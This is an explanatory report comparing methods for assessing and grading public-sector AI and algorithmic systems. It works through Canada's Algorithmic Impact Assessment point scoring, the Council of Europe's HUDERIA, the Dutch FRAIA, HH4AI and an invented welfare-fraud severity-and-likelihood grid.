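The model has mostly been used in other standards, as far as is documented. Germany's federally funded MISSION KI project published a voluntary quality standard in November 2025, mainly for start-ups and smaller firms whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The benefits software would be outside its scope because the Act lists decisions on eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names the other partners, including the consultancy PwC Germany and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

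Assessors using the standard described in the OECD's *MISSION KI* first decide how much protection a particular use needs. Software that distributes electricity needs little protection against discrimination, but operators and regulators must be able to understand its decisions. The assessors then grade the system from A to D with a catalogue of values, criteria, indicators and observables. Each criterion must reach the grade its protection need requires, which is an A when the need is high. The pass mark for conformity therefore depends on a judgement of risk, and a good grade on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another.

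The standard also encourages technical tests, which makes it harder to pass on paperwork alone. But a pass means only that the documented measures appear appropriate. The standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk, and an outside check is optional. The result lapses if the system's purpose changes or its developers modify it significantly.

The OECD lists no use cases for the standard yet, although VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers companies help with evaluations based on it.

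The specification has also spread through the engineering association IEEE. In November 2024, VDE, IEEE and two French partners combined it with two other frameworks. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) presented the result as the foundation for a trust label, with grades for six principles. The partners then passed it to an IEEE working group, which approved the first version of a draft standard on 22 April 2026. According to IEEE, the draft adds accountability and provides for seven separate scores, which others could use to build rating services and certificates.

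Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have tried the model on two very different systems, a robot that looks for radiological hazards and a program that swaps faces in an entertainment setting. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand found the model workable but thought it lacked a step between values and criteria. They added principles there to specify how to act, since a value such as justice only describes a desirable state. They also argue that no set of indicators will fit every system without changes.

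If the robot and the face-swapping program need different questions, a B on one's label can't mean quite the same as a B on the other's. The designers wanted assessments to fit the context and to let buyers compare products at a glance, so they kept the questions constant and varied the grade that each use requires. This works reasonably well for products that do the same job, such as two benefits systems, and those are mostly what buyers compare.

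### Three other translations

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which it later turned into a self-assessment list called ALTAI. Fraunhofer IAO, a German research institute, summarises the seven requirements as human control, robustness and safety, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. Providers complete the list themselves and can use a prototype web tool the experts built to guide them. The tool turns their answers into recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets each requirement. Like VDE's letters, the chart shows conformity, but it reflects the provider's own opinion of its system.

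UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment takes its values from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021. In contrast, appointed experts chose the values in ALTAI. The team responsible for a system answers the UNESCO assessment's questions mostly in writing, so the main result is a text.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote its tool for public authorities after a study for the Swiss canton of Zurich. *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* starts with four ethical principles: respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, justice and beneficence (doing good). Loi, Mätzener and colleagues took the first three from the EU guidelines and added beneficence, which is well established in medical ethics. They treat control, transparency and accountability as means of achieving those four. They concede that their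 selection is "somewhat arbitrary" but think that little depends on it, because different moral doctrines support much the same practical rules.

The assessment has two stages. In the first, officials complete a checklist about the system's possible ethical effects, and their answers flag any relevant issues. If there are none, the assessment can end there. Otherwise, the flags determine which questions officials must answer on a second checklist. The second stage produces a written transparency report, with no grade. Loi and colleagues illustrate the process by completing both checklists for an invented Swiss version of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime.

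AlgorithmWatch's *Using AI responsibly* requires officials to state the system's goals, how they will measure success, who is responsible for measuring it and what the measurements show. The last requirement avoids the weakness in VDE's question about fairness metrics. To complete its report, the benefits office would have to disclose that the software wrongly refuses single parents three times as often, rather than just have metrics. However, the tool sets no threshold at which this disparity becomes unacceptable, and comparing fifty written reports takes far longer than comparing fifty letters. Loi and colleagues call transparency a necessary condition for ethical conformity, not a guarantee of it.

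The choice of values can change the result even when the facts are the same. Suppose the benefits software runs in a data centre powered by coal. This would lower a separate letter grade for environmental sustainability on the AI Ethics Impact Group's label. In VDE's specification, it would count towards the fairness grade, where good answers about discrimination could offset it. ALTAI combines the environment with society in one requirement, and Loi and colleagues treat the environment mainly as a means to human well-being. None of the six quality dimensions in the MISSION KI standard covers the environment.

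### What ISO/IEC 42005 leaves open

*Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) cites a review of 38 methods that differed considerably in detail, procedures and subject matter. Some concentrated on data and others on consulting the people affected. Some required publication, while others were meant for internal compliance. With so many methods available, an international standard might be expected to settle which questions to ask.

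ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment, from its timing to later monitoring. It does not set a pass mark or provide graded answers like VDE's. The organisation chooses its own indicators and scale, and decides how much harm is acceptable.

Skoric and colleagues divide an assessment into five parts: the norms behind it, the rules of procedure, the method, the involvement of the people affected, and oversight. The method includes the indicators, the scales and the way of weighing competing interests. Skoric and colleagues doubt that one assessment could suit every use, but warn that without adequate norms developers may put their own interests first. ISO/IEC 42005 mainly limits choices about procedure, so two benefits offices could both follow it faithfully while one checks whether claimants understand their refusal letters and the other checks whether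 a manual exists.

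## Canada's questionnaire and how its score is calculated

Canada's federal departments have much less choice than organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42005, because they all answer the same online questionnaire, in which every scored answer has a fixed number of points. The October 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about the safeguards that reduce it (mitigation).

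A department completes the questionnaire twice. It does so first at the start of the design phase, when many answers can only be plans, so the form includes questions that begin "Will you". It answers again before the software goes into production, reporting what it has done, and publishes this second version. It then reviews its answers on a schedule and whenever the software's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at the two highest levels and for those that affect large numbers of people.

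### Where the points come from

The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, and those from the mitigation questions add up to the mitigation score.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, groups served | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who developed and configured it | 9 | 17 |
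| Algorithm | Secrecy, ease of explanation, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision, such as immigration or licensing | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, number of sources, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Who gave their views, and when | 4 | 10 |
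| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 65 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **75** |

Data and impact account for nearly two-thirds of the possible risk points. Kaye (2024) interviewed two members of the Treasury Board team and reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the team sets the points for each question by judging how important the question is compared with the others. Using personal data, for instance, adds points.

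Anyone can look up the weights, because the code is open source. The Government of Canada explains in its notes for programmers that each answer's label ends in its weight. An answer labelled "item1-3" adds three points, and one labelled "item2-0" adds none.

These questions and points come from version 0.10.0, which preceded the 2025 revision:

- "Will the system use data from multiple different sources?" Yes adds 4 risk points.
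- "Will the system interface with other IT systems?" Yes also adds 4.
- "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" The answer "Reversible" adds 1.
- "Does the system enable human override of system decisions?" Yes adds 2 mitigation points.

As the third question shows, even the mildest answer can add a point. A system therefore gets some risk points just for being one that departments have to assess.

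### From points to an impact level

The two scores are combined by a simple rule. If R is the raw impact score and M the mitigation score, then:

- if M is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the current score is R
- if M is 80 per cent of its maximum or more, the current score is R − 0.15R, or 0.85R.

The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of the maximum raw score, 169. The first three columns of the table below come from the Secretariat. The last two follow from its rule and show the raw scores in each band and the raw scores at which the deduction would move a system down a level.

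| Level | Impact | Percentage | Raw score before any deduction | Raw scores that the deduction moves down a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–42 | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–84 | 44–49 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 87–126 | 87–99 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 129–169 | 129–149 |

Suppose the visa software gets a raw score of 95, which is 56 per cent of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If the visa office has 62 mitigation points, it qualifies for the deduction, and the current score falls to 80.75. That is 48 per cent, or Level II. If the office has only 59, the score remains 95 and the software stays in Level III.

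With a maximum of 75 mitigation points, the threshold is 60. Any office with 60 to 75 points gets the same deduction for its safeguards, and an office with 59 gets none. The threshold changes whenever the Secretariat changes the number of mitigation points available. With a maximum of 77, for example, it would be 61.6, so an office would need 62 points to get the deduction.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and for most raw scores it doesn't change the level. A system with 120 points stays in Level III however good its safeguards are. But for the visa software, with 95 points, a single mitigation point could determine whether an officer has to make the final decision, because the directive requires this at Level III but not at Level II.

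Some raw scores, such as 43 and 86, are missing from the table because they fall between the published bands. A score of 86 is 50.9 per cent, which falls between Level II and Level III. Rounding to the nearest whole number would put it in Level III, but dropping the decimals would put it in Level II. The Secretariat's published instructions don't specify which method is right.

Departments can also earn mitigation points for things they have to do anyway. The directive requires every department to test its data for unintended bias and to give people any available recourse. In version 0.10.0, a documented process for testing the data and a recourse process were worth two points each. However, a department can't lower its level simply by carrying out the duties that the level imposes. It would have to complete a new assessment with updated information.

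### The employment insurance model

One published assessment shows how the points for individual answers lead to an impact level. Employment insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed with version 0.10.0, Employment and Social Development Canada reports about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013 and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a machine-learning model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could close the files where the model predicted no change and prioritize the others.

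The assessment has a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* listed maximum scores of 126 and 46, which apparently applied to version 0.10.0. On that scale, the raw score is 24 per cent, which is Level I. The mitigation score is 63 per cent of its maximum, too low for a deduction, but the department didn't need one to reach Level I.

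Of the 30 risk points, 18 came from questions about data. The model used personal information (4 points), drew on several sources (4) and was connected to other IT systems (4), and smaller items made up the rest. Questions about impact added 9 points. The department chose "little to no impact" for rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, at one point each. Reversible effects added one point, brief effects added one, and partial automation of the decision added two. The remaining three points came from the type of decision and the consequences of not deploying the model.

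Some facts supported a low rating. The model dealt with claims that had ended or gone dormant, agents checked a random sample of those it expected not to change, and an officer would recalculate any file a claimant asked about. Still, several answers are open to question.

The department described the worst case as a claim that deserves a higher benefit but that the model classifies as unchanged. To show that the economic impact would be small, it wrote that the model accurately identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90 per cent of the unchanged claims, in which case the other 10 per cent give officers unnecessary work. Or it could mean that 90 per cent of the claims it labels unchanged really are. One in ten of those labels would then be wrong, and some of those claimants might be owed money but have little reason to ask about a recalculation,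 because they wouldn't know they needed one.

The answer "partial automation" is debatable for the same files. The questionnaire defines it as software that supports an officer with recommendations or other outputs. But if staff close files because the model predicts no change, and an agent reviews only a random sample of them, the model's prediction nearly determines the outcome for the rest.

Other answers don't address the questions. When asked why the effects on people's rights would be small, Employment and Social Development Canada replied that the model aims to reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. It pasted the same paragraph under equality and dignity. It explained the small environmental impact by saying that officers could focus on files that need attention. These written explanations earn no points, so a poor one doesn't affect the score.

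Two of the scored answers seem to contradict each other. The department answered yes when asked whether the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. It also answered yes when asked whether the information was used in a closed system with no connection "to the Internet, Intranet or any other system", which added one mitigation point. Both answers are in the published version, but the mistake, if it was one, didn't affect the level.

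Three more risk points would have brought the raw score to 33, or 26 per cent, and put the model in Level II. The department would then have had to notify claimants about the model, analyse its effects on different groups, and have an outside expert review it. It had consulted no one outside the federal government and had not analysed the data for differences by gender and other characteristics.

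### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, which applied to the employment insurance model. The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert; publish the review or a summary | As Level II | At least two experts; publish the review or a summary |
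| Notice | None | Tell people in plain language that software plays a part | As Level II, and publish a description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | Publish a general explanation of common results | Also explain individual refusals and regulatory actions to the person concerned | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
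| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department's duties include consulting its lawyers from the concept stage, monitoring the results and publishing information on how well the system works. The 2023 version let departments publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of getting an expert review.

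The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to increase transparency, improve testing and monitoring, and make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Higher levels still require more rigorous peer review and more human involvement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains the draft that officials proposed in November 2024. Its largest changes were at the bottom of the scale. Even at Level I, a department would have to notify the people affected, give its staff basic training and get approval from the programme's assistant deputy minister. Under this draft, the employment insurance department would have had to tell claimants about the model despite its low score.

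The draft also gave people a larger role at the lower levels. Software could still decide alone at Levels I and II, but staff would take part in quality assurance and could override the software's decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would review each recommendation for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would lose the option of publishing in a journal, and the expert reviewers would examine the impact assessment as well as the software. A reviewer who sees only the software might miss a wrong answer in the department's assessment.

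No score prevents a department from using a system. Even at Level IV, a department may go ahead if it fulfils the demanding duties and gets the Treasury Board's approval. The AI Ethics Impact Group, by contrast, wanted regulators to prohibit the uses in its highest risk class. The directive's designers also did not define how good a system has to be. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told members of parliament that departments had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet", according to openparliament.ca, but that nobody had developed one. A department's level can therefore require an expert review, but it does not specify what error rate the expert should accept.

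These duties also have limited legal force. Mabkhout's *Directive* cites the Canadian directive as an example of government instruments that guide officials' discretion without being truly legally binding. The 2023 version included a section stating that the Treasury Board could respond to non-compliance with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, but the 2024 draft omitted that section.

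### Unknown answers and self-scoring

When officials don't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because an office gets no credit for a log of software changes if nobody knows whether it keeps one. It has the opposite effect for the risk questions. An office that has never investigated how long a wrong refusal affects an applicant would choose "brief", the option with the fewest points. An office that had investigated, and found that the effects can last for years, would get a higher score and possibly heavier duties.

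This gives departments a reason not to look too closely, although the Secretariat tells them to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. A cautious assessor would assign the highest risk score to an unknown answer until the department produced evidence for a lower one. The instruction on unknown answers applies to both assessments, though it is easier to defend in the design phase, when a department can't know everything about software it hasn't built yet and should be able to fill the gaps before the second assessment.

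The 2025 revision lets departments answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represents the people they serve and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). They then have to explain why, so readers of the published assessment can see a gap that a reassuring answer would have hidden. Most questions, including those on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible, have no such option.

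The second feature that invites criticism is that the department scores itself and doesn't have to involve the Treasury Board's team. Benoit Deshaies, who helped lead that team, told Kaye in 2024 that assessments had improved over five years but were still uneven. IT departments had often led the early ones, and he thought technical experts without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for the task. He and his colleague Dawn Hall recommended teams that combine several kinds of expertise. The Secretariat also recommends this in its instructions but doesn't require it.

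According to the introduction to version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, departments' answers stay on their own computers, and they can use the questionnaire as many times as they need. During design, a team can therefore try out different answers to see how a change to its plans would affect the impact level. But a team could also change its answers without changing its plans, and publish only the version with the lower score.

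Outside experts could catch some wrong answers, but departments need them only for systems rated Level II or higher. If officials underestimate a system's risk and rate it Level I, they don't need a reviewer who might notice the mistake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat issued its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* in January 2025 to make reviews more consistent. Reviewers should disclose conflicts of interest, and the guide recommends consulting people from the affected groups where possible. These review measures would not have applied to the employment insurance model.

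### How the questionnaire has grown

The number of questions has almost doubled since the first version, which dates from when the directive was still a proposal.

| Version | Questions | Maximum raw score | Maximum mitigation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived first version | About 57 | – | – |
| 2019 | About 60 | – | – |
| Before the 2025 revision | 85 | 126 | 46 |
| 2025 revision | 106 | 169 | 75 |

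The counts for the first two versions come from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* and from OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019), an entry in a collection of tools for public bodies. OECD OPSI reported that the questionnaire took at least 35 minutes to complete. The introduction to version 0.10.0 gave the same minimum, although the questionnaire had around 80 questions by then.

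The questionnaire has grown through regular reviews of the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat originally had to review the directive every six months, according to its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, and later every two years. For the third review, in 2022, officials consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions and civil society organisations. The Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments* identified as one gap that departments did not have to justify adopting AI based on a programme's needs and aims. In 2023 the Secretariat therefore added questions about the reasons for automation, and one about barriers for people with disabilities. It has also added questions about personal information and about data with people's identities removed.

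The 2025 revision concentrated on the software itself. Previously, the only scored questions about the algorithm were whether it was a trade secret and whether it was hard to explain, and the single question about the system carried no points. The algorithm and system areas now have nine questions each. Departments must state who developed the software, whether it keeps learning while in use, and whether it takes account of protected characteristics such as race. They must also state whether they have checked for proxies, which are other details that can indirectly reveal such a characteristic, as a postcode can reveal ethnicity.

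Many of the new questions are about evidence. Officials previously only had to describe a process for testing data. They now also have to report whether they have compared the system's performance for people of different ages, languages, races and other characteristics, whether they found differences, and whether those differences are justified. Other questions cover consultation with the people the system affects most, and training to prevent staff from trusting its recommendations too readily.

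The Secretariat also changed some of the older wording. Officials used to estimate the effects that a decision "will likely" have on people's rights, as version 0.10.0 put it, but in the 2025 text they estimate the effects it "could" have. A serious but improbable harm counts for more under the new wording, so a careful official might choose a higher rating for the same software. The Secretariat also removed the question about whether the stakes were very high, and replaced the one about whether clients are particularly vulnerable with one about whether the programme serves "equity denied groups".

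Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. A raw score of 33 was Level II under the old version, at 26 per cent of the maximum, but is Level I under the new one, at 20 per cent. The questions also differ between versions. Departments could use the previous version until the end of 2025, so the date of an assessment from the second half of that year doesn't show which scale applies, and the reader has to find the version number.

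If Employment and Social Development Canada reassessed its model today, it would have to state whether the training data represents the people who claim employment insurance and whether it had consulted the claimants most affected. It would also have to rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, including claimants whose benefit should have gone up but whose files the model marked as unchanged.

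## Scoring by severity and likelihood of harm to rights

Canada's questionnaire scores a system's effect on people's rights as one factor among many, while several European methods assess systems only against a list of legal rights. For each right, such as privacy, the assessor estimates how severely the system could harm it and how likely that harm is. These grades measure risk, so a "low" for privacy doesn't certify that an organisation handles personal data well.

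The steps are broadly these:

1. Identify the rights that the system affects and the people who hold them.
2. Estimate the severity of the harm: how grave it would be for each person, how many people it would reach, and whether anyone could put it right afterwards.
3. Estimate how likely the harm is.
4. Decide whether there is a good enough reason to interfere with the right. Lawyers ask whether the system would achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), whether a less harmful method would do (necessity), and whether the gain is worth the harm (proportionality).

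For example, the visa software could lead to a wrong refusal that keeps a couple apart for two years. An officer could later reverse the refusal but not restore the lost time, so an assessor would rate the harm as grave and only partly reversible. In the fourth step, the assessor would ask whether the office could clear its backlog another way, perhaps by hiring more officers.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to assess risks to human rights. The Council's guidance on how to do this, called HUDERIA, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*, a proposal that Britain's Alan Turing Institute submitted in September 2021. According to the Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first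 part of a more detailed model a year later. Neither is binding, and states that have joined the convention may use other methods.

The methodology has four elements:

1. Context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The team describes the system, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, lists the rights at stake and makes a first estimate of the risks.
2. Stakeholder engagement. The team consults people whom the system may affect. Its members also consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice.
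3. Risk and impact assessment. The team re-examines its first estimates in more depth and looks for harms it missed.
4. Mitigation plan. The team decides what to do about each harm. It should preferably avoid the harm altogether by changing the system. The next best options are to reduce the harm, to restore people to their earlier position and, last, to compensate them.

The team revisits the assessment when the system or its surroundings change. Organisations can reorder the elements or use only some of them.

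COBRA ends with a triage, so that teams don't spend months assessing harmless software. At this point the team also answers what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, so it can end a project before anyone has built anything. The questions cover whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair to different groups, and whether the organisation has the staff to manage the risks.

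In both COBRA and the later assessment, the team rates each possible harm on its probability and on three variables that together make up its severity. Scale is how serious the harm would be. Scope is how many people it would affect and for how long. Reversibility is how far those people could return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort. The team should consider different groups separately, because the same event can harm them differently. If benefits stop for two months, a claimant with savings may get through, but one without savings may be evicted.

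The Council of Europe suggests that teams consider a method for combining the four variables, such as a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, but it doesn't supply one. It adds only that the method may account for both serious harms to a few people and slight harms to many. Two agencies that built different matrices could therefore apply HUDERIA to the same software and reach different risk levels.

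The detailed model of 2026 helps more with finding risks than with rating them. It lists risk factors in a system's field of use, design and deployment, and describes 17 areas of concern, from privacy to the environment. A separate table matches these areas with fields of public life. For decisions about public benefits, it lists seven: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, freedom of belief, property, health and social protection, and children.

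The model also gives examples of how many people a system might affect. Its "very large" example is an identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. Its "small" example is a chatbot at a local organisation with 60 employees, which tells survivors of domestic violence about their rights and about shelters. The figure of 60 leaves out the survivors, who are the people at risk. A wrong address for a shelter could also lead to a survivor's death, so the harm can be severe even when the scope is small.

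The Council of Europe published the methodology and the model together in April 2026, but it had not yet written the resources for stakeholder engagement. So far, teams have only the general guidance to help them decide which groups to consult and how.

### The Dutch FRAIA

The Dutch government uses a method that depends more on discussion. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment, or FRAIA (IAMA in Dutch), for the interior ministry in 2021. According to Council of Europe slides (2024), more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made it their standard for high- and medium-risk algorithms. Organisations can use it for simple rule-based software as well as AI.

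The first version is available in English as the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022). Its four parts cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and software it will use, how staff will use the results, and which fundamental rights are at stake. A second version followed in February 2026, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), an announcement on a Dutch government website. The second version adds a fifth part for the final decision and labels the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the EU's AI Act.

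The second version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that four to seven people work through the questions together in one room, with someone to lead the discussion. The team must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The report suggests two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with time in between for the lawyer to research the relevant law.

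In the rights part, the team brainstorms which rights the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows the list to those it will realistically affect. Next, the lawyer checks specific laws, such as those on equal treatment, and looks for court rulings with concrete criteria. If the laws and rulings give no complete or satisfactory answer on whether the interference is lawful, the team rates its severity. Otherwise, the team skips to the final part.

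The team judges severity by how important the affected aspect of the right is and how much of the right would be left once the algorithm was in use. An aspect is more important the closer it is to basic values such as autonomy, dignity and equality. A limited interference with a less important aspect is usually "light", and a far-reaching one close to the core of the right is "serious". Mixed cases, such as a slight restriction of a very important aspect, are often "medium".

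This rating determines how strong the case for the algorithm has to be. If the interference is serious, the algorithm must be highly effective and there must be no real alternative. If it is light, a small improvement may be enough, and the team needn't study every alternative. If the team can't explain why using the algorithm would be reasonable, it has to go "back to the drawing board".

FRAIA has no separate rating for the likelihood of harm. In the final part, the team estimates how likely the algorithm is to deliver its benefits, but not how likely it is to cause the listed harms. People who want the algorithm therefore can't dismiss a harm by calling it improbable. But an unlikely harm and a near-certain one can get the same rating if the team considers both realistic.

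The team doesn't add the severity ratings up to a total either. It lists the interests that the algorithm would serve and those it would damage, and writes advice on whether to use it and under what conditions. A senior official or politician then decides. Gerards and colleagues write that this weighing can never be completely rational, because it is very difficult to objectively compare things as different as cost savings, efficiency, privacy and the environment. A total score would require that comparison, and whoever set the points would have made it in advance for every algorithm.

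The designers also want the discussion for its own sake. A data scientist may know that a model uses postcodes, and a caseworker may know which postcodes have mostly immigrant residents, but neither would see the problem alone. In *FRAIA in action*, a report on the Dutch pilots, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) warn against treating the document as a formality. The disadvantages are that the outcome depends on who takes part and that completed FRAIAs, like AlgorithmWatch's written reports, are slow to compare.

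### HH4AI

Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues (2025), from the University of Milan and the consultancy Deloitte, designed *HH4AI* to shorten such assessments for organisations that want to comply with the AI Act. The method uses a series of filters so that staff examine only the risks that seem to matter for their system.

In Phase 0, staff describe the system, the field it operates in and the stage it has reached, such as development or use. These facts determine which questions appear on the human rights checklist in Phase 1. Each question belongs to a criterion, such as data governance or human oversight, which corresponds to certain rights. Only criteria that the answers show to be highly relevant go on to Phase 2.

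There, the responsible employee considers concrete scenarios in which the system could violate a right, and provides evidence of any existing safeguards. The employee assesses four things: the effect on individuals, the effect on society, the effort needed to reverse the harm, and how long it would last. The scenario then gets one of three labels:

- "Relevant" means a significant impact that requires immediate action.
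- "Partially relevant" means a moderate impact that may require action.
- "Irrelevant" means that the scenario doesn't apply or has no meaningful impact.

The results include a table, a chart and a list of corrective actions, each with a person or department responsible for it.

Ceravolo and colleagues give no rule for combining the four judgements into one label, so two employees could weigh them differently. Likelihood isn't one of the four. The last label also covers both a scenario that can't happen and one that happens often but does little damage, which a reader might want to tell apart. Ceravolo and colleagues plan to add numerical measures of fairness, reliability and transparency to Phase 2.

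Their own example shows a danger of filtering. It is a hypothetical chatbot that collects information from patients and writes reports for medical staff. In Phase 0 they exclude the questions about generative AI because they say the system has no generative functions, but they also describe it as using a large language model to generate the reports. A question about whether the chatbot might add a symptom that the patient never mentioned would presumably be removed at this stage and be missing from the later ones.

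In the same example, the data governance criterion stops at Phase 1 because the organisation has policies for limiting the use of personal data and checking outside sources. Human oversight reaches Phase 2 because staff were accepting the chatbot's recommendations without a proper check. That scenario is rated "relevant" at first, then "partially relevant" once the organisation introduces procedures for overriding the system. Fairness also reaches Phase 2 because the chatbot's limited accessibility features could exclude some users. The Phase 2 assessment finds that some groups are underrepresented, and the remedy is to test for bias regularly and revise the training data.

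### Rating a welfare-fraud model

None of the three methods comes with a ready-made grid of severity and likelihood, but the Council of Europe allows one, and it is easy to build. To use it, the assessor finds the row for the severity of the harm and the column for its likelihood.

| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
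| Serious | Medium | High | Very high |

In this invented example, a city pays benefits to 20,000 people. It wants to use a model that combines their tax, housing and energy records to select 1,000 recipients a year for a fraud investigation. It plans to stop the selected recipients' payments during the investigation, which usually takes two months.

In a trial, the city let payments continue while investigators checked the 1,000 people the model had selected. They found fraud in 200 cases. Of the 800 innocent people, 400 came from the 5,000 recipients born abroad and 400 from the other 15,000. The model had wrongly selected 8 per cent of recipients born abroad and just under 3 per cent of the rest.

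| | Privacy | Non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The city combines records that reveal who lives in a home and how | Innocent people born abroad lose their payments more often than other innocent people |
| Scale | Moderate: the records are revealing but contain no medical files or messages | Grave: two months without income can lead to debt or eviction |
| Scope | All 20,000 recipients, every year | About 400 people a year |
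| Reversibility | Partial: the city can delete the file, but investigators have already read parts of it | Partial: the city can repay the money but can't restore a lost home |
| Severity | Medium | Serious |
| Likelihood | Likely: the model can't work without combining the records | Likely: the trial revealed the pattern, and the model hasn't changed |
| **Rating** | **High** | **Very high** |

The second rating depends on which event's likelihood the assessor estimates. The table gives the likelihood that the model will select innocent people born abroad more often than others. The assessor could instead have estimated the chance that a given innocent person born abroad would lose payments in a given year. That chance is about 8 per cent, which many people would call unlikely, and the rating would fall from "very high" to "medium" though the facts are the same. The table's approach is better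 because the scope already reflects how many people the harm reaches. If the assessor also uses the small individual chance, the harm to 400 people barely counts.

The city could reduce the second risk by continuing payments until investigators prove fraud. Innocent people born abroad would still face more investigations than others, but they wouldn't lose their income, so the severity might fall to "medium" and the rating to "high". To avoid the harm altogether, the city would have to find out why the model selects them so often, and change it. Dutch organisations can get help with this from NTA 8047, a technical agreement on managing bias in profiling algorithms, which Digital Government announced in July 2026.

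The grid leaves out whether the city needs the model at all. Suppose officials also try a simpler check that compares recipients' declared income with their tax records. Among the 1,000 people it selects, investigators find 180 cases of fraud. The check uses no housing or energy records, and it wrongly selects people born abroad no more often than others. By the FRAIA standard, the model's 20 extra cases could hardly justify a serious interference when such a good alternative exists, and the city should drop the model. If the simpler check had found only 40 cases, the decision would be much harder.

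A Dutch team might not get as far as a rating, because its lawyer would first check whether equal treatment law allows a difference of this size. If it doesn't, the model is unlawful whatever its rating.

### Whether rights can be graded

Some people object to grading harm to rights at all. In their view, rights are legal limits on what a government may do, and it can't justify violating them by pointing to the benefits. The fraud model might save a little money for every taxpayer in the city, while a few hundred families lose their income. Rights exist largely to protect people like these families when a majority would gain from treating them badly. A grid turns the wrong done to them into a quantity, and officials may then assume that large enough savings can make up for it.

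The labels can also mislead. Unlawful discrimination doesn't become acceptable because an assessor rates it "medium", and a court decides whether the city has broken the law. On the grid above, a serious violation that is unlikely gets the same rating as a light one that is likely. That may be sensible for planning building repairs, but the law bans some acts, such as torture, even when cases are few or the purpose is good.

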